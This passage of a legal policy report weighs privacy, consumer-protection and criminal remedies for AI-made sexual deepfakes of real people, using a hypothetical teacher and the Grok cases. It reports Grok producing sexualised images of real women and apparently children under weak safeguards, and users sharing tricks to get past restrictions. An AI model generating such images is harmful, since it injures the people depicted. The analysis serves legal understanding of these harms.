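The Spanish authority would accept the teacher's complaint but would probably not decide it. When data processing affects people in several EU countries, the GDPR puts the authority in the country of the company's main establishment, usually its central administration in the EU, in charge of the case. Many large American technology companies have put theirs in Ireland. The rule lets a company deal mainly with one regulator instead of more than two dozen, and it should prevent contradictory orders about the same product.

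Ireland would investigate and send a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, including Spain's. If one of them raises a reasoned objection and Ireland rejects it, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, which includes every national authority. The Board has a month, extendable by another, to reach a binding decision by a two-thirds majority. If it fails, it has two more weeks to decide by a simple majority. The GDPR sets no deadline for the investigation that precedes the dispute.

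The rule has exceptions that could help her. In urgent cases the Spanish authority can impose measures in Spain for up to three months without waiting for the Irish authority. A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so any national authority can act against it if the GDPR applies. The GDPR would apply to a foreign "nudify" site that offered its service to people in the EU, but not to one that dealt only with customers elsewhere. If she sues, the Irish authority's lead role doesn't bind her, because a Spanish judge would hear her case.

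In February 2026, the Irish regulator opened a privacy inquiry over sexualised images that Grok had produced for users of the social network X. Chan (2026), in *Musk's Grok chatbot faces EU privacy investigation over sexualized deepfake images*, reports that Ireland leads because X's European headquarters is in Dublin. The regulator is examining whether X complied with the GDPR, and a violation can bring a large fine.

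### Whether a platform is responsible for a user's post

In December 2025 the Court of Justice rejected a defence similar to one a platform might raise here, that the user alone decided to publish the image (CJEU, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23*, 2025). In 2018 an unidentified person had posted an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace owned by Russmedia, falsely presenting a woman as offering sexual services and including her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed the advertisement within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it. A first court awarded her €7,000, but an appeal court reversed the award because it saw Russmedia as a mere host.

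The Court of Justice held that Russmedia was a controller too, because it had published the advertisement for its own commercial purposes and its terms of use let it copy, modify and pass on whatever users posted. A marketplace in that position must identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them and check that the advertiser is the person shown. If the advertiser is someone else, the marketplace must refuse the advertisement unless the person shown has explicitly consented or another exception applies. It must also take measures against copying by other sites. The EU's immunity for hosting companies does not excuse it from any of these duties.

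Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling extends. Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, notes that many other services have equally broad terms, allow anonymous posting and earn advertising money from what users post. She thinks the reasoning could cover ordinary posts, especially intimate images. A note on LexBlog urges caution because the case involved a marketplace, a severe breach of privacy and sensitive data. The teacher's case shares the last two features and differs mainly in that her image appeared as a post, not an advertisement.

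The duty to check in advance would be much harder for a social network to meet than for a classified-advertising site. EU law forbids governments to impose a general duty to monitor everything users post. The Court said its ruling imposes no such duty but, as Woods notes, did not explain why. A platform may have to scan every post to find the sensitive ones, and anonymous posting may become difficult if it has to check who is posting about whom. Because the advertisement dated from 2018, the Court applied the immunity rules of an older directive, which the Digital Services Act had replaced by the time of the judgment. The Court relied on wording in the directive that the new act does not repeat, so a platform could argue that the answer is now different. British courts may take account of the judgment but do not have to follow it.

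### The American privacy torts

American law has no general equivalent of the GDPR, so the teacher would have to rely mainly on the four torts into which the scholar William Prosser sorted privacy cases in 1960. Citron examined each of them, and they fit a fake less well than a real photograph.

| Tort | What it covers | Leaked real nude | Fabricated nude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Spying on someone's private place or affairs | Yes, if someone recorded it secretly | No, because nobody spied on her |
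| Disclosure of private facts | Publishing private facts with no news value | Yes | Doubtful, because the image shows no fact |
| False light | Recklessly giving the public a false and offensive impression of someone | Rarely | Yes, if viewers could believe it |
| Appropriation | Using someone's likeness, in many states only for commercial gain | Rarely | Rarely |

False light is the best fit, but some states, including Texas and Florida, do not recognise it. It also depends on deception, as does defamation, the claim for damage to reputation. If the user had captioned the picture "AI-generated", he could argue that he had deceived nobody. The teacher might be about as distressed, because her pupils would still be passing round a nude with her face on it.

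The separate tort of intentional infliction of emotional distress does not depend on truth or falsehood. A plaintiff would have to prove extreme and outrageous conduct and severe distress. Citron reports that a plaintiff in a case over real intimate images won $6.4 million but was unlikely to collect much of it because the defendant had almost nothing. Plaintiffs also usually have to sue under their own names, which draws more attention to the images. Some legislatures have responded with new laws, such as a 2019 California statute that lets a person sue over sexually explicit digital fakes to which she did not consent.

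Constitutional law supports a different argument from the one based on dignity. Citron defends restrictions on deepfake sex videos partly by arguing that American free speech law does not protect deliberate, harmful lies. That argument is sound for a fake presented as real, but it does little to justify restricting one labeled as fake. To ban both, a legislature has to argue that the depiction itself causes the harm.

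### Whether a fake can be private

It seems odd to call a fake nude an invasion of the teacher's privacy, because it reveals nothing true about her. If privacy law protects only secrets, the user has not violated it.

Warren and Brandeis thought that privacy law should ignore whether a published matter was true, since the right was to prevent one's private life from "being depicted at all". They were answering publishers who might plead truth as a defence, but the same reasoning works against a user who pleads falsehood. The English Court of Appeal took a similar position in *McKennitt v Ash* (2006), a dispute over a book about the folk singer Loreena McKennitt. It held that the question is whether information is private, not whether it is true.

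The GDPR covers fakes more clearly. It defines personal data as any information relating to a person, and its rules on accuracy and correction would make no sense if false information were excluded. In the Russmedia judgment, the Court of Justice held that a claim about a woman's sex life was sensitive data even though it was untrue. The photographs in that case were genuine and only the claim was false, whereas the teacher's picture is itself fake. The difference is unlikely to matter, because both cases attach something sexual to an identifiable real woman. Woods considers non-consensual intimate images clearly sensitive data. A fake of the teacher in a bikini is less clearly sensitive, but it would still be personal data, and anyone publishing it would need a legal ground.

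Labeling the image as fake does not defeat the privacy claim. The image relates to the teacher whether or not anyone believes it is real, so the GDPR covers a captioned fake that might fall outside Denmark's ban on realistic imitations.

### When the person in the picture does not exist

When a generator invents the whole person, nobody is identifiable, so nobody can ask for erasure, complain or sue under privacy law. But if the invented woman happens to look like the teacher and people take the picture to be of her, she can argue that it relates to her through its effect. The people whose photographs were used to train the generator may also have a claim, but only over the training. Some Americans also have a claim under Illinois's biometric privacy law if a company scanned their faces without consent.

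If the user made a "face swap" by putting the teacher's face onto existing pornography, the performer whose body appears has also lost control of her image, though she may be hard to recognise without her face. The GDPR does not cover the dead, though individual countries may protect them, as Denmark proposes to do. Harms that do not fall on any identifiable person need another legal category. For instance, where the law makes an invented image itself illegal, a prosecutor can bring a case without finding a victim to make the claim.

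### Against the user, the platform and the tool's maker

The unknown user is liable under almost any version of privacy law, but the teacher cannot sue him until she learns who he is. In Europe she can ask the platform for any available information about where it got her data. The platform may cite his rights and refuse to identify him, or it may have only a disposable email address for him.

The victim has a much better case against the platform in Europe than in the United States, where Section 230 blocks privacy tort claims against a platform over what a user posted. In Spain she can demand that the platform erase the image, and go to the data protection authority or a court if it refuses. If judges extend the Russmedia ruling to social networks, she could also claim that the platform should have stopped the image before anyone saw it.

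Data protection law can also reach the company that runs the image generator. When the user uploads her staff photo and the company's servers edit it to undress her, the company is processing her data, even if the result never appears on a platform. Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. *X marks the spot* (2026), a note by the law firm Macfarlanes, reports that the UK's data protection authority opened investigations into X and xAI in February 2026 to establish whether they had used people's data lawfully and built safeguards into Grok. The online-safety regulator could investigate X as the place where images spread, but not xAI directly, because the Online Safety Act did not then cover every kind of chatbot.

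This route depends on the company handling the photo. If the user downloads a free model and runs it at home, its developer may never receive the teacher's data. The user is then the only obvious controller, and the household exemption may protect him until he posts the result.

Critics of privacy law say that rights this broad mostly go unenforced. Anyone in the EU can complain to an authority, which must handle complaints about everything from doorbell cameras to social networks. Under the lead-authority rule, the cases against many of the largest companies then go to Ireland, a small country. Giving the teacher wider rights against a platform in Dublin would not give the Irish regulator more investigators.

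Supporters can point out that the teacher can sue at home instead of waiting for Ireland, though this could also take years. The Romanian woman sued at home, and more than seven years after the advertisement appeared, the Court of Justice was still only telling her national court how to interpret the law. An organisation with its own lawyers could pursue such a long case more easily than a teacher could. Whether the organisation could also claim compensation on her behalf would depend on the country where she lives.

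## The case for treating it as a wrong to consumers

Under consumer protection law, an attorney general can respond to the fake nude of the teacher by suing the company behind the image generator, either for misleading the public about its safeguards or for selling a product that injures people. The teacher does not have to complain or give her name. Privacy law leaves enforcement to her or to an organisation acting for her.

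Consumer protection law also already exists. The FTC Act has banned unfair or deceptive practices in commerce since 1938, every state has a similar statute, and none of them needs a new clause to cover AI. The Danish government, by contrast, was still trying to pass its amendment more than a year after announcing it. The consumer statutes also cover AI harms that don't involve faces or voices. The Florida Attorney General's Office has sued OpenAI under the state's deceptive and unfair trade practices law, alleging among other things that ChatGPT encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves.

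Supporters mainly argue that consumer law can change how a product is designed. A takedown request deals with one picture, while a court order to filter prompts and outputs prevents many later ones. Their best recent example is the states' case against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Without needing any teenager to be a party, the states alleged that Meta had built addictive features and failed to warn young users and their parents about known risks. A court refused to dismiss those claims in 2025, according to the Virginia Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Jones Issues Statement at Start of Trial Against Meta*. Meta then settled for nearly $17 billion and has to change its business practices, according to the same office's *Attorney General Jones Secures Transformative Settlement with Meta*.

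### The tests for deception and unfairness

The FTC set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement, and Congress wrote the test for unfairness into the FTC Act in 1994. State laws differ, but many state courts look to the federal tests for guidance. Applied to the company whose generator made the teacher's picture, they work roughly as follows:

| Test | Element | How it might apply |
|---|---|---|
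| Deception | A claim, omission or practice is likely to mislead | The company says it blocks nudes of real people, and it doesn't |
| Deception | It would mislead a consumer acting reasonably | An ordinary user would believe the claim |
| Deception | It is material, meaning likely to affect a consumer's choices | People sign up, or post photos, because they think the tool is safe |
| Unfairness | The practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury | People in the pictures lose work or face harassment |
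| Unfairness | Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury | The teacher never used the tool and had no way to opt out |
| Unfairness | Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it | A filter would cost little and leave the tool useful |

A company can deceive consumers with a true statement that leaves a false overall impression, or by staying silent about something a customer would want to know. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. Maryland law goes further, since a practice can violate it even if no consumer was misled or harmed. Baltimore, whose own ordinance follows the Maryland definitions, relied on that rule when it sued X and xAI in March 2026 (*Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. X Corp*).

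A practice can be unfair regardless of what the company promised, but substantial injury may be hard to show for a fake nude. The FTC wrote in a 1980 policy statement that emotional impact will not ordinarily make a practice unfair by itself. A lawyer would therefore stress the teacher's suspension from work, or the cost of getting copies removed, more than her distress. The City of Baltimore also invoked public policy, quoting the 1980 statement. That support is limited because since 1994 the FTC has been able to use public policy only as additional evidence, not as the main reason for calling a practice unfair.

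### How Virginia and Oregon framed the Grok images

On November 23, 2026, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, and two companies it owns, xAI and the social network X. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls these the first state lawsuits against SpaceX over Grok. Virginia filed in a state court in Richmond and Oregon in Multnomah County, each under its own consumer protection statute.

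Both suits arose from sexualised pictures of real people, mostly women and some of them apparently children, that spread across X soon after Grok's image tools opened to all users in December 2025. A consumer statute does not forbid making such a picture, so each state had to base its case on something the companies did as sellers.

Virginia alleged that the companies falsely claimed to have safeguards and to enforce them (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). That allegation makes the victims the users who were misled, rather than the people shown in the images. In *Recent Press Releases* (2026), the Virginia Attorney General's Office says the suit seeks justice for the millions of Virginians with X accounts whom the company falsely reassured that their data and images would be safe. A woman whose photo Grok undressed may be one of those account holders,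 but Virginia can win the suit whether or not she is.

The state still uses the product's design to show that the reassurances were false. According to Rankin, Virginia alleges that Grok's published instructions told it to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean someone under age. It also argues that most major AI developers had built their products to refuse sexualised images. Virginia says that xAI merely made the abuse profitable when it responded to the outcry by restricting image generation to paying users.

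Oregon's claims are broader. *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) describes claims that the companies misrepresented Grok's safety, failed to disclose known risks, and engaged in "unconscionable" practices. Oregon also alleges that Grok lacked precautions the state calls standard in the industry: adequate pre-release testing by people trying to break the product, filters on prompts and outputs, outside evaluation, and monitoring of the tricks users share for getting round restrictions.

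xAI replied that the people who made these images had deliberately broken its terms of service and worked hard to get past its protections. It said it had tightened them promptly and now screens every prompt and checks every output. The last point could help the states, because it suggests that such screening is feasible, though it does not prove that xAI could have had it working in December 2025.

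### What the states have to prove

On January 14, 2026, X's safety account made the most specific promise in the two cases, announcing that technical measures now stopped the Grok account on X from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Virginia calls X's January statements misleading, partly because people could still make such images with Grok's separate app and website. X can answer that its announcement covered only the account on X. A court would have to decide whether an ordinary reader would have understood that limit or concluded that Grok could no longer make such images at all. Oregon also relies on later tests in which Grok still produced sexualised images in some circumstances.

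The companies' general policies are less specific. X has a "zero tolerance" policy on child sexual exploitation, and xAI bans it too. The companies could argue that these are rules for users, and that nobody reads a ban as a guarantee against violations. Baltimore argues that Grok itself made the forbidden images, so the company broke its own rule. The city also quotes a web page that calls deepfakes "strictly prohibited" in Grok's "Spicy" mode, and presents it as the defendants' marketing. The page is not on xAI's main domain, so Baltimore would need to show that the defendants were responsible for it.

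The states' claims also partly conflict, because they say the companies both hid how weak the safeguards were and advertised that weakness. Virginia notes that xAI promoted Grok from the start as willing to answer "spicy" questions that most other AI systems reject. The more openly a company sells a permissive product, the harder it is to claim that a reasonable consumer expected a strict one. The states can respond that a user might expect Spicy mode to produce nudes of invented people and still believe the company's assurance that it would not undress real ones.

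To win penalties, the states also have to prove wilfulness. Under Oregon's statute, a company acts wilfully if it knew or should have known that its conduct was a violation. Oregon's evidence includes the reports of suspected child exploitation that companies send to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. According to Silverman, the state alleges that reports from xAI and X rose from 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January 2026, and that fewer than 13,500 of the more than 135,000 reports xAI submitted contained enough information for investigators to act on at first. The figures suggest the companies knew about a serious problem. But the rise may partly reflect closer checking after the outcry, and the totals cover more than Grok's images.

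Section 230 is the other obstacle. The states respond that they are suing over the companies' own statements and product design, not over users' posts. The same argument worked for Virginia at an early stage of its case against TikTok. According to the Virginia Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Miyares' Suit Against TikTok Moves Forward*, a Richmond court let all of the state's consumer protection claims proceed in 2025, holding that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment barred them. Another trial judge does not have to follow that ruling, but Virginia has an additional argument against xAI because Grok generated the pictures itself, whereas TikTok mostly shows videos that users made.

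### Penalties, refunds and deleted models

Virginia is asking for $2,500 for each wilful violation, and the total depends heavily on what counts as a violation. If a court counted each misleading announcement, the total for ten would be $25,000. If it counted each account holder who was misled, the total for a million people would be $2.5 billion. The state has left the number to be proved at trial. Oregon's statute allows up to $25,000 per wilful violation, so the count matters even more there.

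Both states also want the court to bar further violations and make the companies surrender what they gained. Nanguneri (2026) reports in *Oregon sues Musk company over tool on X* that Oregon is asking for any profits from the tool. Making the companies surrender profits avoids having to put a price on a victim's distress, but they will argue that few users paid for this one feature. The restriction to paying users may make some of the money easier to trace.

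The FTC has weaker financial tools than the states. It usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. It can seek penalties when a company violates an existing order or a more specific rule, as it can under the platform provisions of the Take It Down Act. For decades it also asked federal courts to order companies to return money to consumers, relying on a section of the FTC Act that mentions only injunctions.

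The Supreme Court ended that practice in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). Scott Tucker's payday-loan companies had misled borrowers about the cost of their loans, and a lower court had ordered him to pay $1.27 billion. The justices held unanimously that a power to stop conduct does not include a power to order repayment for past conduct. The FTC can still seek refunds, but the process is slower. It must first win a case before the agency itself, then go to court within a limited time and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The ruling concerned a federal statute, so Virginia and Oregon can still seek repayment under their own laws.

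The FTC has turned to ordering companies to delete data and models, partly because it is hard to get money from them. Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, told users that it would not apply face recognition to their pictures unless they turned the feature on, but the feature was on by default for most users. The company also used some of their photos to develop face recognition that it sold to other businesses. In a 2021 settlement, Everalbum paid no fine but agreed to delete the face data it had collected without consent and the models it had trained on users' photos.

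The pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a similar order in 2023. It had used face recognition on its cameras to look for suspected shoplifters, and false matches led staff to follow, search or accuse innocent customers. Rite Aid had to delete the images and any models built from them, and could not use face recognition for surveillance for five years. Both companies settled, so neither case tested whether a court would order deletion over a company's objection.

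Deleting the model suits some AI harms better than others. Everalbum's wrong was how it got its training data, so deleting the model took away the benefit. The main complaint about Grok is what it produces, which a court could address by requiring filters. Deletion would fit Grok better if a state proved that X had promised to keep users' photos safe and then let xAI train on them. Even then, it would not remove copies of the teacher's picture that strangers had already saved.

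### What the person in the picture gets

The teacher may never have opened an account with the platform or the generator's maker. Nobody made her a promise, so a deception case would be about promises made to other people. If the state won, it would keep the penalties. Refunds would go to customers who had paid, and she paid nothing. She would benefit from better safeguards, as everyone would, but only after the harm was done. Consumer law does not cover the user who made the picture, because he was not running a business.

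The teacher fits better under an unfairness claim. Baltimore argues that consumers cannot avoid the harm because Grok can make images of them without their notice or participation, which is the teacher's situation. The FTC has treated people in this position as injured consumers before. In 2015 it settled with Craig Brittain, who had run a "revenge porn" website that posted women's nude photographs with their names and contact details. The women were not customers of the site. Brittain had to destroy the pictures and could not post others without the subject's consent.

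Even then she would depend on an official to bring the case, because the FTC Act gives individuals no right to sue. Many state consumer laws do, but they often require a loss of money or property. Mealey's *Minors Sue XAI Over Grok's Alleged Creation Of Illegal Nude Images* (2026) reports that three minors sued xAI in California in March 2026 over sexual images that Grok had allegedly made of them, partly under the state's unfair competition law. Since 2004 that law has required private plaintiffs to have lost money or property, and they can win court orders and repayment but not damages. The minors also sued under laws on child sexual abuse material, which fit their injury more directly. The voice actors who sued Lovo were in a stronger position under New York's consumer law, since the company was selling their voices.

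A depicted person's complaint can still strengthen a public case. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok Undressing Controversy* describes a woman who says X refused to take down a deepfake of her, which stayed up for three days. If the teacher reported her picture to a platform that bans such images and the platform refused to act, her report would be evidence that its published rules were misleading.

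### Companies that promise nothing

Critics say that a law against deception punishes companies for making promises. A "nudify" site that advertises exactly what it does has deceived nobody. If Virginia wins, cautious companies might make their safety policies vaguer, and users would know less.

A company can't always avoid a deception claim by staying silent, because omitting a material fact can also deceive, as Oregon has pleaded. A large platform would also struggle to operate without published rules, since advertisers expect them. But a company could disclose the risk plainly and keep the dangerous feature. Only an unfairness claim covers that case, and courts have applied unfairness to companies that deceived nobody.

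*FTC v. Neovi* (2010) is the closest precedent. Neovi ran a website where users could create and send cheques, and did little to check that they had authority over the bank accounts they named. Fraudsters used it to draw on strangers' accounts. The company argued, much as xAI does, that its users were to blame. The federal appeals court for California and other western states held Neovi liable for an unfair practice because it had created and delivered the cheques itself and had reason to expect fraud. The account holders were not its customers. But Neovi's cheques caused financial losses, which a victim of a fake nude may not be able to show.

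The reply also works only where the statute allows it. Virginia's consumer law bans a list of practices and deception in general, but it has no general ban on unfairness, so the state built its case around misstated safeguards. Oregon can use its ban on unconscionable tactics, although the statute's examples mostly concern businesses that exploit their own customers. Baltimore was able to plead unfairness separately from deception.

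The last part of the unfairness test is easy to meet for a site that exists only to undress people, since there is little benefit to weigh against the injury. It is harder to meet for a general image generator, because its maker can argue that stricter filters would also block lawful art and consensual nudity. A judge would have to decide how much of that loss consumers should accept to protect people like the teacher.

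## The case for treating it as a crime

Unlike consumer law, criminal law covers the user who made the teacher's picture. A prosecutor can charge him whether or not he earned any money from it, and the teacher doesn't have to own the photograph or pay a lawyer.

In the United States, victims led the campaign for such laws. Holly Jacobs started her campaign in 2012 after several failed attempts to get help from the police, according to *Victim‐survivors proposed solutions to addressing image‐based sexual abuse* (Eaton, 2024). A year later she founded the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a victims' group that the law professor Mary Anne Franks later led. Franks and the privacy scholar Danielle Citron then made a full argument for a specific offence in *Criminalizing Revenge Porn* (Citron and Franks, 2014). They were writing about real photographs, but most of their reasoning applies to fakes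 too.

### What a prosecution can do that a lawsuit can't

Citron and Franks want the law to condemn the publication of nude pictures without consent, as well as compensate the victims. A lawsuit treats publication as a dispute between two people, but Citron and Franks see it as a form of sexual abuse that also harms society. They point out that voyeurism laws already punish people who secretly film someone undressing, even though nobody touches the victim.

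Their other arguments are practical. Many victims cannot afford to sue, some because they lost their jobs over the pictures, and schools have dismissed teachers whose nude photographs appeared online. A user with no savings has little reason to fear damages, but a conviction stays on his record.

Police can also find out who the user is. They can make the platform hand over the IP address behind the account, ask the internet provider whose address it is, and search his devices with a warrant. An American victim can sue an unnamed defendant and ask a court to make the platform identify him, but she pays for that herself and cannot send officers to search his computer.

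These powers depend on how serious the offence is. Florida prosecutors charged Jacobs's former boyfriend with misdemeanor cyberstalking only after she had contacted a US senator's office. Investigators traced one of the posts to his internet address, but he said that someone had hacked him. To test that claim, they needed a warrant for his computer. The prosecutors decided they could not justify one for a misdemeanor and dropped the case.

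Older offences often did not apply. Harassment laws usually require repeated conduct, so a single post could fall outside them however far it spread. In a 2014 New York case, a man posted his ex-girlfriend's nude photographs on Twitter and sent them to her employer and her sister. A judge dismissed the harassment charge because the man had not sent the photographs to her.

Evidence that criminal penalties deter people is thin. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative (2017) surveyed 3,044 adults, of whom 159 admitted having shared a sexual image of someone without consent. They could choose more than one thing that might have stopped them, and 96 chose having to register as a sex offender, 88 chose prison and 74 chose being sued. About as many chose a minor criminal offence as a lawsuit, with 71 choosing one under state law and 73 one under federal law. People are poor judges of what would have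 stopped them, but the answers suggest that criminal law deters more than a lawsuit only when the penalty is heavy.

### What the Take It Down Act makes a crime

The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) notes that the act's criminal provisions took effect when the president signed it on May 19, 2025. Those provisions cover anyone who knowingly publishes an intimate image of an identifiable person online. U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) calls AI-made images "digital forgeries" and sets slightly different tests for them.

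| What the prosecutor must also prove | Real image of an adult | AI-made image of an adult | Any image of a minor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent or privacy | The publisher knew, or should have known, that she expected privacy | She did not consent to publication | Nothing further |
| Public interest | She had not exposed the content publicly or commercially herself, and it is not a matter of public concern | The same | Nothing further |
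| Intent or harm | He meant to harm her, or the publication did harm her | The same | He meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse someone |
| Longest prison term | Two years | Two years | Three years |
| Longest term for a threat to publish | Two years | 18 months | Three years if real, 30 months if AI-made |

For adult victims, the prosecutor can rely on actual harm, including psychological or reputational harm, instead of proving malice. This matters because 126 of the 159 people in the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative's survey said they had only been sharing the image with friends and had not meant to hurt anyone.

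An AI image counts as a forgery only if a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, could not tell it from an authentic one. A user who wrote "AI-generated" across the picture could therefore argue that he had committed no offence, much as he could under the Danish draft. Courts will have to decide whether a caption beside the picture counts as part of the image.

A judge must order anyone convicted to pay the victim restitution and to forfeit the proceeds and personal property used in the crime, which could include a phone or computer. The Act does not punish making or keeping a fake nude.

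### Making, sharing and possessing

Other countries draw the line in different places. The table compares their specific offences for images of adults. Images of children fall under stricter laws everywhere.

| | Making | Sharing | Possessing or viewing | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | No | Yes, if published online with intent to harm or actual harm | No | Two years |
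| France | No | Yes, even with one other person | No | Two years, or three if published online |
| England and Wales | Yes, and requesting | Yes | No | Six months for making or requesting; two years for sharing with intent to cause distress |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes | Seven years for making or sharing; three for possessing or viewing |

France's sexual deepfake offence, created in May 2024, covers sexual montages and AI-generated sexual content that reproduce a person's image or voice without consent. It applies even when the content is obviously fake or labeled as fake, unlike France's general deepfake offence, which exempts such content.

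In England and Wales, sharing an intimate deepfake without consent, or threatening to, was already an offence under the Online Safety Act 2023, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* made it an offence to create one. The prosecutor has to prove that the user intentionally made the image, that the person shown did not consent, and that the user did not reasonably believe they had consented. The prosecutor does not have to prove harm or a plan to share the image. The user has a defence if they prove a reasonable excuse, and the government must review within two years how that defence is working.

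A separate offence of requesting an image covers someone who asks a stranger on a forum to make a fake nude image of a colleague. It applies even if nobody makes the image, and wherever in the world the stranger is. Parliament passed both offences in 2025, but they did not come into force until February 6, 2026. According to the law firm Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), the government decided to act because of the controversy over Grok.

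South Korea went furthest in criminalizing sexual deepfakes. Before September 2024, prosecutors had to prove that the maker intended to distribute the deepfake. Parliament removed that requirement, raised the maximum sentence from five years to seven, and made it a crime to buy, keep or watch such images.

Making or possessing a file is easier to prove than publishing it, because police who find it on a phone don't have to show who controlled an anonymous account. But criminalising making and possession also gives police a reason to search private files that nobody else has seen.

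### Convictions, seizures and arrests

James Strahler, a 37-year-old man from Columbus, Ohio, became the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act when he pleaded guilty in April 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes* describes his campaign against at least six women between December 2024 and June 2025. Strahler made a pornographic video that appeared to show one of them with her father and sent it to her co-workers. He also put the faces of local boys into sexual videos and posted them online. He had more than 24 AI platforms and 100 web-based models on his phone.

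A judge sentenced Strahler to 15 years, according to 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. The Act probably accounts for little of that sentence. Publishing a forgery carries at most two or three years, and Strahler had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. The Act could not apply to anything he had published before May 19, 2025, near the end of his campaign. His victims included former partners, so the case is weak evidence of how police would find an offender the victims didn't know.

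In June 2026 the federal government used the Act against a whole website. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* reports the seizure of CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which showed fake pornography of politicians, journalists, athletes and entertainers. Italian police had alerted the Americans, who shared evidence with France under the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime. French police then arrested a man in Nice on French charges. French investigators counted about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people, along with 200,000 user accounts, according to TechSpot.

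None of those 14,000 people had to sue, and a judge needed only probable cause to approve the seizure, a much lower standard than a conviction requires. Seizing a domain name does not erase copies that users have saved, though. Those users committed no offence under the American act by looking at the images, but they could face prison for it in South Korea.

South Korean police have made far more arrests. In August 2024, news emerged of Telegram chat rooms where members shared AI-made sexual images of people they knew, and police began a crackdown. From January to November of that year, they arrested 573 suspects in deepfake cases, 463 of them teenagers, according to The Asia Business Daily's *4 out of 5 Suspects in 'Deepfake Sexual Crime' Are Teenagers*.

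The Korea Herald reports 1,553 deepfake cases in the year from November 2024. Teenagers made up 61.8% of the suspects, or 895 people, down from 80.8%. Their share may have fallen because the wider law brought in older people who had only kept or watched the images, but the published figures don't count those suspects separately.

Across all online sexual offences, police solved 3,411 of 4,413 reported cases that year, identified 3,557 suspects, 47.8% more than the year before, and held 221 of them in custody. The next crackdown produced 3,430 arrests by October 31, 2026, according to *‘아동성착취물 2000개’ 가지고 있던 20대男 검거* (2026), a report in the South Korean newspaper 이데일리. Deterrence would be hard to detect in these totals, because arrests rise both when police look harder and when the crime spreads.

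The crackdown supports the view that officials' willingness to act matters as much as the law. It began about a month before parliament passed the changes, when police already had a narrower offence available. After it started, reports of deepfake crimes rose from an average of 1.85 a day to 6.98.

### When a company can be charged

xAI says that people who use Grok to make illegal images should be prosecuted. Virginia, Oregon and Baltimore blame the way the company designed and described its product. The two positions are compatible, since the user chose the victim and typed the request, while the company decided what Grok would agree to make. But an offence of publishing or making an image fits the user much better than it fits the company.

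To convict a company under the Take It Down Act, a prosecutor would have to show that it knowingly published the image. A company whose image generator only returns a file to the user has probably not published anything. Grok's account on X, however, posted images publicly in reply to users. Section 230 does not bar a federal prosecution, but knowledge would still be hard to prove because software produced the images without any employee looking at them. Missing the Act's 48-hour removal deadline is not itself a crime.

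People who run sites devoted to such images are easier targets. When federal prosecutors indicted Hunter Moore, who ran a well-known "revenge porn" site, in December 2013, they charged him with conspiring to hack into women's accounts. Citron and Franks noted that he faced no charge for publishing the pictures. The CFAKE seizure, by contrast, was based on publication alone.

In England and Wales, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* now makes it a crime to make or supply anything, including software or an online service, for use as a generator of fake intimate images. The test is whether a reasonable person would consider that the company had done so. The company has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable steps to prevent people from making images without consent. Directors and managers who consented to the offence or connived at it are also guilty, and the maximum sentence is three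 years.

This defence would make filters and testing, the subject of the American consumer suits, central to a criminal trial, and the company would have to prove that its precautions were good enough. The offence came into force on June 29, 2026, so it does not cover what Grok did the previous winter. A "nudify" app is an obvious target, but the maker of a general image generator could argue that it did not supply its product for that use. If the company is based abroad, a prosecutor would also need to show that offering the tool to people in England counts as an act done there.

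Elsewhere, prosecutors have to rely on general rules about helping others commit crimes. South Korean police opened an investigation into Telegram in September 2024 for possibly aiding and abetting the spread of sexual deepfakes, according to OPB's *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes* (2024). Telegram said it had been removing content reported from South Korea. French prosecutors are also investigating the platform X.

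### The teacher as a witness

The teacher could report the picture of her to the local police, as people did in Strahler's case before the FBI took it over. She would not need to know who the user was, and the investigation would cost her nothing. She has a good case that the elements of the federal offence are met, because her face is recognisable, she never agreed to publication, the picture is of no public concern, and it has harmed her standing at work.

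But the prosecutor would control the case. He could decline it, accept a guilty plea to a lesser charge or drop it halfway through, as happened in Jacobs's case. Federal law entitles victims to confer with the prosecutor and to speak at sentencing, but gives them no veto. If the user denied the charge, the teacher would probably have to testify about how the picture had affected her, with the picture in evidence.

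A conviction would bring her restitution for losses such as therapy and missed pay, up to what the user could afford. If he had $10,000, as in the earlier example, she could collect at most that much at first. If he had never published the picture and a colleague had found it on his laptop, she would have a case in England but no federal case in the United States.

### Proof, police time and teenage suspects

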